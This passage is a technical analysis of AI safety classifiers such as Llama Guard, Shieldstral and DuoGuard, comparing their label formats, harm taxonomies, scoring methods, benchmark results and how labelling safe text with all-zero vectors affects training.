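The message is the same threat in every row. In the last row, "safe" means only that the message violates none of the categories in the prompt. An all-zero vector is limited in the same way. Before 2024, all zeros was the correct label for "how to shoplift" in OpenAI's service because the policy didn't cover shoplifting. OpenAI had to train a new model to add it, whereas a developer using Llama Guard can change what "safe" means from one request to the next by editing the categories in the prompt.

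Being able to delete individual categories matters because some of them cover useful text. In the current list, specialised medical advice is one of the prohibited categories. A hospital's chatbot would violate it by correctly explaining a drug dosage, so the hospital would want to delete that category and keep the one on self-harm.

The last row of the table also shows a flaw in the method. Suppose a text describes a plan to assault someone, and the annotator files it under Violence & Hate. If training removes that category and leaves Criminal Planning, the plan now fits the definition of Criminal Planning, because no other listed category covers it, but the altered example is still labelled "safe". Inan and colleagues don't discuss such cases, which can't be identified from a single recorded category. Some training examples may therefore have taught the model to overlook a category that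 was in the prompt.

Meta made the alterations finer for Llama Guard 2. The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, describes how Meta created a set of hard examples by taking an existing text and having a larger model, Llama 2 70B, write an alternative policy description that would reverse the label. For instance, a guide to opening a lock without a key might violate a policy against helping burglars but comply with one that allows information for locksmiths. To label the guide correctly under both policies, the model has to use the policy description and not just the category name.

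### One category against everything, or against safe text only

The generated list has no scores, so Inan and colleagues measured performance on each category by putting only that category in the prompt and using the probability of "unsafe" as its score. Scoring six categories this way takes six runs of the model.

The Llama Guard paper calls one scoring method 1-vs-all. When the category is hate, hateful texts are the positives and all other texts are negatives, including violent and sexual ones. The alternative, 1-vs-benign, leaves out texts with other harms, so the only negatives are safe texts.

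The second method makes a classifier look better than it is. For example, a test set might have 10 hateful texts, 10 violent ones and 80 safe ones, and a classifier might flag as hate 9 of the hateful texts, 6 of the violent ones and 4 of the safe ones.

| Scoring | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-vs-all | 9 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 1-vs-benign | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

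The classifier is the same in both rows, but 1-vs-benign omits the six violent texts that the classifier mistook for hate. Violent texts are often hard negatives for hate, so the method removes some of the hardest cases. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that it can give optimistic results. They used it for competing services because those services' fixed outputs don't map straightforwardly onto each of Meta's categories, and they scored Llama Guard by the stricter method.

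Llama Guard was still well ahead on Meta's prompts:

| Category (AUPRC) | Llama Guard, 1-vs-all | OpenAI, 1-vs-benign | Perspective, 1-vs-benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.578 |
| Sexual Content | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.243 |
| Criminal Planning | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
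| Suicide & Self-Harm | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 |

Much of this gap reflects differences in the policies rather than in the quality of the classifiers. OpenAI's service had no category for weapons or drugs at the time. Under 1-vs-benign, a classifier that scored texts at random would get an AUPRC of about 0.02 for weapons and 0.07 for drugs, so OpenAI's 0.035 and 0.085 are only slightly better than chance. Llama Guard's lead on self-harm is stronger evidence of a better classifier because OpenAI's service did cover that category, though the test set has only about 22 self-harm prompts.

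### Results on other test sets

The overall verdict is easier to compare because every classifier can produce a score for "unsafe". For services with several outputs, this score is the highest category score.

| Test set (AUPRC) | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
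| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had a large lead on Meta's own data, where it had trained on similar examples with the same policy. On OpenAI's set, it scored slightly below OpenAI's service. None of the three systems had trained on ToxicChat, which contains about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and chatbots. On that set, Llama Guard led OpenAI's service by 0.038.

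On OpenAI's set, Llama Guard's AUPRC also depended on the policy in the prompt. It was 0.837 with Meta's six categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. Adding two to four examples per category, including harmless ones that resembled the harm, raised it to 0.872 and put Llama Guard ahead of OpenAI's service.

These gains are small for a model promoted for its ability to follow a new policy. The set has only 1,680 texts, and the paper gives no margins of error. The model already reached an AUPRC of 0.837 with the wrong policy in its prompt, so most of its performance must come from a general notion of harm that the two policies share. That is good for robustness, but AUPRC over the whole set isn't a strong test of whether the model follows the policy it is given. A better test would change the policy so that the correct answers change too, as the training method does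 when it removes a violated category.

When fine-tuned on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match a plain Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it. Without fine-tuning, the plain model didn't reliably produce "safe" or "unsafe", so Inan and colleagues set its score to zero.

### From six categories to fourteen

A classifier does best on a test set that follows its own policy, which makes comparisons between guard models unreliable. With Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, Meta moved to the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta said it hoped other developers would adopt the same standard.

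Llama Guard 2 covers 11 of the 13 MLCommons hazards. Meta left out defamation and elections because a guard can't judge them without current facts and a way to check claims. Llama Guard 3 covers all 13 and adds a fourteenth category for attacks on code interpreters, the tools a language model uses to run programs. Judging defamation and elections still requires current facts, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* recommends more complex systems for applications that are highly sensitive to defamation, elections or intellectual property.

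Llama Guard 4 uses the same fourteen codes, with these definitions in the model card that NVIDIA hosts:

| Code | Category | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | terrorism, murder, assault, animal abuse |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | fraud, theft, drug crimes, unlicensed firearms, hacking |
| S3 | Sex-Related Crimes | trafficking, sexual assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child Sexual Exploitation | content that describes, enables or endorses the sexual abuse of children |
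| S5 | Defamation | verifiably false claims likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialized Advice | financial, medical or legal advice, and claims that dangerous things are safe |
| S7 | Privacy | nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's security |
| S8 | Intellectual Property | possible violations of other people's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate Weapons | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives |
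| S10 | Hate | content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race or religion |
| S11 | Suicide & Self-Harm | encouragement of suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual Content | erotica |
| S13 | Elections | false information about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code Interpreter Abuse | denial-of-service attacks, escapes from an isolated environment |

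Deng and colleagues reused categories from this list for DuoGuard, which labels safe text with twelve zeros.

The codes changed meaning between versions. S10 was self-harm in Llama Guard 2 and has been hate since Llama Guard 3. An application that showed crisis resources for every S10 would, after an upgrade, show them to people who had written hate speech. A developer can avoid this by routing on the category's name instead of its code.

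Some boundaries between categories are also hard to apply. Meta's sample code gives Llama Guard 4 the question "how do I make a bomb?" and shows the output "unsafe" with the code S9. But the definition of S9 covers only high-yield explosives such as cluster munitions, and a question about a home-made bomb could equally belong under violent crimes. The sample output in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has two codes, "S1,S2", so the current format allows the question to be labelled with both categories. The model cards don't report how many training examples have more than one code.

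### What Meta measured

The published results for later versions measure whether the model was right to write "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard 2's card gives a miss rate for each category, from 4.2% for violent crimes to 27.7% for self-harm. A self-harm text counted as caught if the model wrote "unsafe", even with the wrong category code after it, so the 27.7% it missed were all labelled "safe". The false positive rate was below 1% in every category.

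Meta's model cards for Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 don't report the accuracy of the generated list of codes. The 2023 paper scored individual categories, but with only one category in the prompt at a time, which is a different task from listing the violated categories out of six. A developer who wants to use the codes for routing would have to test them first.

On Meta's internal test of English responses, Llama Guard 3 8B classified text as safe or unsafe more accurately than Llama Guard 2. Its F1 was 0.939, against 0.877 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.805 for GPT-4, and its false positive rate was 4.0%, down from Llama Guard 2's 8.1%. In seven other languages, its F1 ranged from 0.834 for Thai to 0.943 for French. For code interpreter abuse, the false positive rate fell from 67% to 12.5%.

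Meta added harmless prompts, in several languages, that a language model would probably refuse. For code interpreters, it concentrated on safe requests close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. These are hard negatives, similar in purpose to OpenAI's "black blanket" sentences. The choice of safe text matters both for Llama Guard, which labels it with a word, and for classifiers that label it with a row of zeros.

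None of these figures transfers well to another test set. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.915 on the test in its own model card and 0.877 on the test in Llama Guard 3's. Llama Guard 3's results fell much further. It caught 93% of unsafe English responses on the test in its own card, with a false positive rate of 4%, but only about 65% on the later test that Meta used for Llama Guard 4, with a false positive rate of about 14%. Llama Guard 4 scored 69% and 11% on that later test. Meta doesn't explain the drop, but the later test gives every category equal weight, so poor performance on rare harms lowers the score more.

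### Smaller models, images and Llama Guard 4

Meta added two models to the third generation. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a version of Llama 3.2 1B with the thirteen MLCommons categories, small enough for phones and similar devices. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* describes a model that classifies an image together with the text of the prompt. It accepts one image per prompt and works best with English text. Neither model is meant to detect code interpreter abuse, for which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for the third generation recommends the 8B model.

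Llama Guard 4 is a twelve-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. Meta released it on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer in Scout has one shared block that processes every token and sixteen others that a router selects from. Meta removed the router and the sixteen blocks, then trained the remaining model on safety data. About three-quarters of that data was text only, and the rest included at least one image.

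In Meta's internal tests, filtering users' prompts with Llama Guard 4 prevented more violations than filtering the model's responses, but led to more refusals. A prompt filter blocks an unsafe prompt even if the assistant would have answered it safely.

Meta's documentation still listed Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model in March 2026, and no successor seems to have appeared since. Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and advised developers to add guardrails. But the model card, which arpecious reposted in *Optime 30B*, lists no guard model among the released files.

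Other companies have adopted the output format. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes a guard built on one of Meta's general models that also labels text safe or unsafe, then lists the violated categories from a taxonomy of 23.

### One yes-or-no question per policy

When Inan and colleagues put a single category in the prompt, Llama Guard checked text for that harm alone. Some guard models always work this way. Google's ShieldGemma takes one policy and outputs whether the text violates it. Mistral, a French AI company, released a similar model in 2026. *Introducing Shieldstral* describes it as an open classifier for text and images with three billion parameters.

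Shieldstral's input has an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text. The model answers with a single word. Its score comes from the probabilities of the two allowed answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.30, the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, which excludes the 0.10 that went to other tokens. Harmless text again has a positive target, the word "no", but the model gives a separate answer for each policy. A text is safe when every answer is "no", which is equivalent to an all-zero vector whose entries come from separate runs of the model.

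Unlike the generated list, this gives each policy its own score, which can have its own threshold. It also keeps one harm from lowering the score of another in the same text, and lets a developer add a policy without retraining or renumbering anything.

Mistral's model card for Shieldstral, hosted by FriendliAI, tells developers to send a separate query for each policy, so checking fourteen policies takes fourteen runs. The runs can happen at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait fourteen times as long, but each one adds computation. The question also comes before the text in Shieldstral's input. A language model of this kind can reuse earlier work only up to the first point where two inputs differ, so it has to process the whole text again for each question.

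Shieldstral must process at least 14,000 tokens to answer fourteen questions about a 1,000-token conversation. Llama Guard 4 processes the conversation and the list of categories once, then writes a few tokens. Llama Guard 4 is four times as large, and compute per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so Shieldstral's smaller size stops saving compute after about four questions. Including the length of the policies, which this estimate ignores, would favour Shieldstral a little. Encoder models such as GLiGuard and LionGuard 2, which compete with Llama Guard 4 and give safe text its own output, also avoid these repeated runs.

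False positives also accumulate. If each of fourteen questions had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, 13% of safe texts would get at least one wrong "yes". Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold that suits one question may still be too low for fourteen.

Mistral offers a shortcut in which a developer names all the categories in the instruction and asks one broad question, "Is this content unsafe?" This gives a verdict in a single run, but no category. The developer could then ask the fourteen specific questions only about the texts that the broad question flags. If 3.4% of texts were unsafe, as in OpenAI's traffic, a broad question that caught 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones would send about 7% of the traffic to the second stage, for an average of about two runs per text instead of fourteen. Any harmful text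 that the broad question missed would never reach the specific questions.

According to the same card, Shieldstral has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 on all eleven English benchmarks for prompts and responses. On the WildGuardTest prompts, for example, it scored 88.1% against 74.3%. Mistral chose the benchmarks, and several of them follow policies that differ from Meta's. ShieldGemma, which also answers one question at a time, scored only 46.0% on the WildGuardTest prompts, so the format alone can't explain Shieldstral's lead. The benchmarks test only the overall verdict, so they don't measure how well fourteen separate answers would identify the harms in a text.

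## DuoGuard, which labels safe text with twelve zeros

DuoGuard, a guard model from February 2025, gives every text twelve probabilities, one per harm category. Its training data mark safe text with twelve zeros. The model has no separate output for harmless text, whereas Llama Guard answers "safe" and Shieldstral answers "no". Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the model and how they made its data in *DuoGuard*. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026 as *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*.

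Safety data is plentiful in English but scarce in French, German and Spanish, and Deng and colleagues' DuoGuard paper is mostly about a way to generate the missing examples. The paper covers the label design in only a few lines, but DuoGuard is still the clearest published case of all-zero labelling because the loss, the labelling rules and the code for the final verdict are all public.

### Twelve outputs and one loss

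Deng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general language model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layer, which scored every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces twelve logits. A sigmoid turns each logit into a probability. The model classifies a text in a single pass, without generating any tokens.

The new layer is small, with only 12 × 896 = 10,752 weights, because Qwen2.5-0.5B represents each token with 896 numbers and the layer has twelve outputs. OpenAI's 2022 classifier gave each category its own hidden layer to stop the categories interfering with one another. In DuoGuard, each category has only 896 weights of its own, and all twelve share the layers below.

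The loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the categories and averaged over the N texts in the training set:

L = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c [ y_c · log p_c + (1 − y_c) · log(1 − p_c) ], with c running from 1 to 12

Here y_c is the text's label for category c and p_c is the predicted probability. For a safe text, all twelve terms are −log(1 − p_c), so the loss approaches zero only if all twelve probabilities do.

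The paper introduces this loss after its theoretical sections, which treat the guard as a binary classifier with a single label of +1 or −1 for each text. The proof of convergence covers that binary version. Deng and colleagues add the twelve categories "to further enhance performance", but they don't measure whether the categories improve it.

### Eleven of Llama Guard 3's categories and a new one

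The DuoGuard model card lists twelve categories. Three cover crimes (violent, non-violent and sex-related). The others are child sexual exploitation, hate, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, intellectual property, specialized advice and jailbreak prompts. The appendix of the published paper also gives the total as twelve but lists only eleven, omitting hate.

Eleven of these are among the fourteen categories that Meta gives for Llama Guard 3, and they are the same eleven that Llama Guard 2 covered. DuoGuard has no output for the other three, which are defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. A message that gives voters the wrong polling date should therefore get twelve zeros, just as "how to shoplift" once got eight zeros from OpenAI's service. Judging defamation and election content requires current facts, which a half-billion-parameter model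 is even less likely than Meta's to have learned.

Deng and colleagues describe their setup as similar to the one in Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models. They use Meta's categories but don't generate the verdict as text, so DuoGuard's input doesn't include the category definitions. A hospital that wants to allow medical advice can ignore DuoGuard's output for specialized advice, much as it would delete a category from Llama Guard's prompt. But the hospital can't add a category or change a definition without retraining the model.

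Unlike the other categories, which describe subjects, the twelfth describes a technique. It covers jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. A prompt that uses an elaborate role-play to ask for stolen card numbers could get a one for both non-violent crimes and jailbreak prompts. If the same role-play asked for a harmless recipe, the jailbreak output alone could make the verdict "unsafe". That may suit developers who want to stop attacks early, but "unsafe" then no longer means that the text contains a harm.

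### Turning two million texts into label vectors

The seed data consists of real examples from more than thirty public datasets. It contains about 2.06 million texts, 81% of them in English. Some datasets label texts as "toxic" or "non-toxic", some use their own harm categories, and others contain only one kind of text.

Deng and colleagues first sorted the texts into safe and unsafe, using each dataset's own labels or its subject. They then assigned one or more of the twelve categories to each unsafe text. They matched the original labels to these categories by hand where the labels were specific enough, and otherwise had Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, choose the categories. The model answered the same question three times, and the team used the agreement between its answers, a technique called self-consistency.

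Repeating the question reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If the model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, at random, the majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time. But if the model applies a definition wrongly, for instance by counting any insult as hate, it will probably give the same wrong answer all three times.

The second step applied only to unsafe texts. A safe text, such as a recipe, was judged safe once, and the team then set all twelve of its labels to zero without checking each category separately.

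The design also requires every unsafe text to have at least one 1, since twelve zeros would mark it as safe. A comment that calls someone a moron is "toxic" in several of the source datasets, but none of the twelve categories covers ordinary insults. The team had to either stretch a category to fit the comment, presumably hate, or leave it out. A vector of only harm categories can't record that a text is harmful in some unlisted way, whereas Llama Guard's format could in principle record "unsafe" with no category code after it.

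### What Deng and colleagues accepted as safe

For several sources the decision about what to count as safe took some care, and the rules differ from one to the next.

One source contains Reddit posts labelled "suicidal" or "non-suicidal". Deng and colleagues kept the suicidal posts as unsafe examples and discarded the non-suicidal ones, saying only that they could not consider these safe. This is probably because nobody had checked them for the other harms. A post with no suicidal thoughts can still contain threats or racial abuse, in which case at least one of its twelve labels should not be zero.

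Discarding the non-suicidal posts left only unsafe posts from this source, so a classifier could lower its loss by treating an unhappy first-person post in Reddit's style as a sign of self-harm. The discarded posts included natural hard negatives for that category. With binary cross-entropy, the team could have kept them by including the self-harm term with a label of 0 and leaving the other eleven terms out of the sum. The paper doesn't mention this option. The team did reduce the number of suicidal posts containing "kill" or "suicide" so that the classifier would rely less on those words.

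The team took comments labelled "non-toxic" from a Kaggle competition on toxic comments and kept only the 82,254 that Llama 3.1 8B also classified as safe. This removes some harmful comments that had been mislabelled as non-toxic. It probably also removes harmless comments that Llama misclassifies as harmful, which would be very useful for training a guard model.

Deng and colleagues were less strict with everyday chatbot prompts. They took a random sample of 150,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations, and treated them all as safe. They do not mention filtering the sample. If 3.4% of the prompts were harmful, as in OpenAI's traffic, about 5,000 harmful prompts would have gone into the training set labelled with twelve zeros.

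In BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers, three annotators labelled each question-answer pair as a whole. Deng and colleagues counted a question as safe only if every label was "safe", and as unsafe otherwise. They kept an answer only if all its labels were "unsafe". The rule for questions leaves few harmful ones labelled with all zeros, but it also marks some harmless questions as unsafe. For example, if a user asks for a short history of a religion and gets a hateful answer, the annotators will rightly label the pair unsafe, and the question will then count as unsafe too.

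The team also added text that is safe but full of alarming words:

- patients' descriptions of their symptoms and other medical questions;
- question titles from a legal forum;
- prompts from SCOPE, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to treat as harmful.

The medical and legal questions are similar to text in one of the harm categories, specialized advice. A question about the right dose of a painkiller gets twelve zeros, while an answer that recommends a dose may get a one. Unlike Llama Guard, DuoGuard receives a single piece of text with no indication of who wrote it, so it has to use the wording to distinguish a request for advice from the advice itself.

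### A generator that looks for the classifier's mistakes

The "Duo" in the name refers to a second model, the generator, which writes new training examples. It is an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that others had modified to stop it refusing harmful requests. One round of the procedure works like this:

1. The generator takes a seed example and writes eight new prompts inspired by it, in English, French, German or Spanish.
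2. Filters remove refusals and prompts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. An unmodified copy of the generator rates how harmful each remaining prompt is from 1 to 5. A prompt from a safe seed must score 2 or less, and one from a harmful seed 3 or more.
3. The current classifier judges the prompts that are left. Those it gets wrong join the training set with the seed's label.
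4. The team trains a new classifier from scratch on the larger set. It also trains the generator to prefer prompts that the classifier got wrong over ones it got right, so that the next batch is harder.

The procedure adds harmless prompts that the classifier flagged to the training set, labelled with twelve zeros. It finds these hard negatives automatically, whereas OpenAI's team had to write its "black blanket" sentences from templates. The algorithm in the paper compares a single safe-or-unsafe label with a single prediction, so it seems that it would miss category errors, such as flagging a hateful prompt only as a privacy violation.

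Selecting prompts on which the classifier and the label disagree is known to risk concentrating wrong labels. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 prompts, and 50 of them have drifted so far from the seed that its label no longer fits. A classifier that judges 90% of all texts correctly will contradict the label on 95 of the 950 well-labelled prompts and on 45 of the 50 badly labelled ones. Bad labels would rise from 5% of all prompts to 32% of those selected. The rating filter is meant to keep the share of bad labels low before selection, but Deng and colleagues publish no estimate of that share. Their instructions also ask the generator to make both safe and harmful prompts "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation", and labels are least certain for such prompts.

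The new examples mainly helped the languages with little data. In the first round, 13% of the synthetic text was English and 35% was German, and scores for German and Spanish rose sharply.

### From twelve probabilities to one verdict

An application usually needs a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The sample code on the DuoGuard model card takes the largest of the twelve probabilities and classes the text as unsafe if that value exceeds 0.5. Mozilla.ai maintains a library that gives many guard models a common interface. According to its documentation page *DuoGuard*, the library applies the same rule and returns the largest probability as the text's risk score.

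The rule is simple, and it shows a developer which category caused a flag. It also ignores eleven of the twelve numbers. Suppose a text gets 0.4 for three categories and almost nothing for the others. The maximum is 0.4, so the text is safe. But if the three probabilities are accurate and the harms occur independently, the chance that the text contains none of them is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.22. The chance that it contains at least one is 0.78. In general, for independent categories,

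P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₂)

Whether 0.4 or 0.78 is more accurate depends on why the classifier is unsure. A message may be a violent threat against a religious group or a line from a satirical play. If it is serious, it is hateful, violent and perhaps criminal in other ways, but if it is satire, it is none of these. The same doubt affects all three numbers, so the chance of harm is about 0.4. A long message might instead contain questionable remarks about tax, a neighbour's address and copying a film. The classifier then has a separate doubt about each remark, so 0.78 is closer.

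If the category probabilities are accurate, the overall probability that a text is unsafe is at least as high as the largest of them. Using the maximum therefore gives the lowest estimate consistent with those probabilities, which may be too low. The independence formula can overestimate the risk.

| Twelve probabilities | Maximum | Formula for independent harms |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.4, nine at 0 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
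| One at 0.6, eleven at 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All twelve at 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the formula flags a text in which no category is at all likely. A sigmoid rarely gives exactly zero, and small errors in the twelve outputs add up. Using the maximum score is safer when a classifier's low scores are unreliable.

The training loss matches the independence formula, because the twelve terms for a safe text add up to −log[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₂)], the negative logarithm of the formula's probability that the text contains no harm. The loss doesn't use the maximum, so it can rank two safe texts differently from the verdict rule. A safe text with one output at 0.6 and eleven at 0.01 has a loss of 0.92 + 0.11 = 1.03, while one with all twelve outputs at 0.09 has a loss of 1.13. The second text has the higher loss, even though the verdict rule classifies it correctly by a wide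 margin and misclassifies the first.

Borderline scores may be uncommon. Deng and colleagues took a classifier trained only on the seed data and plotted its probabilities for the texts it misclassified in French versions of four test sets. The harmful texts it missed mostly had scores near 0, and the safe texts it flagged mostly had scores near 1. If all twelve outputs for a harmful text are close to 0, no way of combining them will correct the error, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 will catch few of the missed texts.

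The sample code cuts off the input after 512 tokens unless the developer changes the setting. A long text with a threat at the end could get twelve low scores because the model never receives the threat.

### How false positives add up

False positives accumulate over DuoGuard's twelve outputs as they do over Shieldstral's separate questions. If each output wrongly flags 1% of safe texts and the errors are independent, DuoGuard wrongly flags 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%, of safe texts overall.

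Among 1,000 messages, 960 of them safe, that makes about 109 false alarms. If the classifier also catches 36 of the 40 harmful messages, only a quarter of its flags are right, even though each output alone has a low false positive rate. To hold the overall false positive rate to 1%, each output could wrongly flag only about one safe text in 1,200.

Assuming independence probably overstates the overall error rate, because the twelve outputs share almost the whole network. A question about killing a computer process, for example, might raise both the violence and the self-harm scores. The overall rate would stay at 1% if all twelve outputs made their mistakes on the same texts, and would be 12% if no two ever did. The twelve separate rates don't determine where the true figure falls in this range, so a developer can find it only by measuring the verdict on safe text.

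Under the maximum rule, adding a category can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one but never the reverse. Each new category therefore catches more harm or causes more false alarms, and usually does both. A developer can reduce the false alarms by giving each category its own threshold and setting a high one for any category that often flags safe text.

### Results on six English test sets

Deng and colleagues compared DuoGuard with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on six test sets. XSTest contains safe prompts that look dangerous along with prompts that really are. RTP-LX is a collection of toxic text in many languages, and XSafety is a multilingual safety benchmark. The others are BeaverTails, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. These are the F1 scores in English:

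| Test set | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | ShieldGemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 36.8 | 44.8 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 36.4 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 62.3 | 30.6 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 43.1 |

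DuoGuard has the best average. It has a sixteenth as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 8B and takes 16 milliseconds per text, compared with 59 for the larger model. Its average falls slightly in French, German and Spanish, to between 72 and 74.

DuoGuard's lead of 11.5 points over Llama Guard 3 8B comes entirely from three of the six test sets. Two of them are ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training portions are in DuoGuard's seed data. Deng and colleagues removed any texts that also appeared in the tests, but DuoGuard was still trained on the same kinds of text, with labels from the same annotation projects. Llama Guard had a similar advantage on Meta's own data.

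The third is RTP-LX, where DuoGuard leads by 43 points. Much of that gap probably comes from a difference in policy. DuoGuard's training data includes several collections of toxic comments, while Meta's list has no category for insults or profanity that don't attack a protected group. A guard that follows Meta's policy should let much of this text through. On the remaining three sets, DuoGuard averages 67.2 and Llama Guard 3 8B 69.3. That is still a strong result for such a small model, though more modest than the headline average.

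DuoGuard trails only on XSTest, by 6.1 points, and on OpenAI's set, by 8.2. XSTest measures how well a guard handles alarming words in harmless prompts, a skill that the medical questions, legal questions and SCOPE prompts were meant to teach. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, we can't tell from the score alone whether DuoGuard flagged too many safe prompts or missed too many harmful ones.

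### Mozilla.ai's measurements

Mozilla.ai has tested DuoGuard and Llama Guard 3 with the same software. According to its page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same dataset version, translation of labels, metric, kind of threshold and test software. By that rule, Mozilla.ai's figures for DuoGuard can be compared with those on its Llama Guard page, but neither set can be compared with the scores in the DuoGuard paper.

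| Test set | Measure | DuoGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | F1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| JailbreakBench | F1 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Aegis | F1 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| XSTest | false positive rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench | false positive rate | 24.2% | 12.6% |

DuoGuard leads on WildGuardMix and Aegis, which both supplied part of its seed data, but trails on OpenAI's set and JailbreakBench, which did not.

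The last two rows directly measure mistakes on safe text. The two models do equally well on XSTest, which suggests that DuoGuard's lower F1 in the paper came more from missed harmful prompts than from false alarms. On OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, DuoGuard flags almost twice as many as the other model. The two rates are what 23 and 12 flags out of 95 texts would give, so the sample may have been small. Still, DuoGuard wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe prompts in this hard test, even though its training set contains hundreds of thousands of texts labelled with twelve zeros.

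DuoGuard also did poorly on prompt injection. It had an F1 of 0.475 on a dataset of injections from the company deepset, which is one of its training sources, and caught 47% of the attacks in a second test. The jailbreak output is the only one of the twelve aimed at attacks like these, so an application shouldn't depend on that output to catch them.

It is unclear which size of Llama Guard produced these figures. The page covers a 1B and an 8B version, and lists the 1B's licence for the default model. If Mozilla.ai tested the 1B, the model's F1 of 0.84 on OpenAI's set is far above the 0.368 that Deng and colleagues found for it. Differences in the prompt format or in how the software reads the output could explain the gap, and DuoGuard's lead over small models would then be partly an artefact of the test.

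### The comparison that Deng and colleagues did not run

The paper's ablations, which change one part of a system to see how much it contributes, all vary the data or the base model. Adding French text to an English training set raised F1 on the French version of OpenAI's test from 51.3 to 65.2 and also helped with German and Spanish. Others vary the amount of text per language and the number of rounds with the generator.

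Every DuoGuard model has twelve outputs. Deng and colleagues never trained the same network on the same texts with a single safe-or-unsafe output, so neither the gains nor the weaknesses on XSTest and OR-Bench can be attributed to the multi-label design. Labelling safe text with twelve zeros may have helped, hurt or made no difference. The paper also reports test scores only for the overall verdict, not for the individual categories.

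The closest to a controlled comparison uses Llama 3.2 1B, the base model of Llama Guard 3 1B. Trained on DuoGuard's data, it averaged 75.7 in English, while Llama Guard 3 1B averaged 45.2. The base model can't explain this 30-point gap, but the training data, policy, label design and output format all differ between the two and could. The data seems the most likely cause, because model size made little difference. A version with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 76.2, only 1.3 points more than the model a third of its size.

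The missing experiment, which would compare training on twelve labels with training on one, would be easy to run. The *DuoGuard* page on Hugging Face lists 2.2 million rows of seed data and 1.12 million rows from the first round with the generator. Anyone could replace each text's twelve labels with a single label, set to 1 if any of the twelve is 1, and train Qwen2.5-0.5B again.

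## What all-zero labels do to the gradients

Deng and colleagues did not measure how labelling safe text with twelve zeros affected DuoGuard, but part of the effect can be predicted from their loss function. Training changes a network according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as a given number in the network rises. For binary cross-entropy, the gradient for each logit is simple enough to work out by hand.

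### From the loss to p − y

Take one category with logit z, probability p = σ(z) and label y. If the label is 0, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). The derivative of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p). The chain rule multiplies the two:

dℓ/dz = 1/(1 − p) · p(1 − p) = p

If the label is 1, the loss is −log p, its derivative is −1/p, and the product is −(1 − p), or p − 1. One formula covers both cases:

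dℓ/dz = p − y

Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers it and a negative one raises it. With the half-trained network from the earlier examples, the threat against a religious group and the question about butchering a chicken give these gradients:

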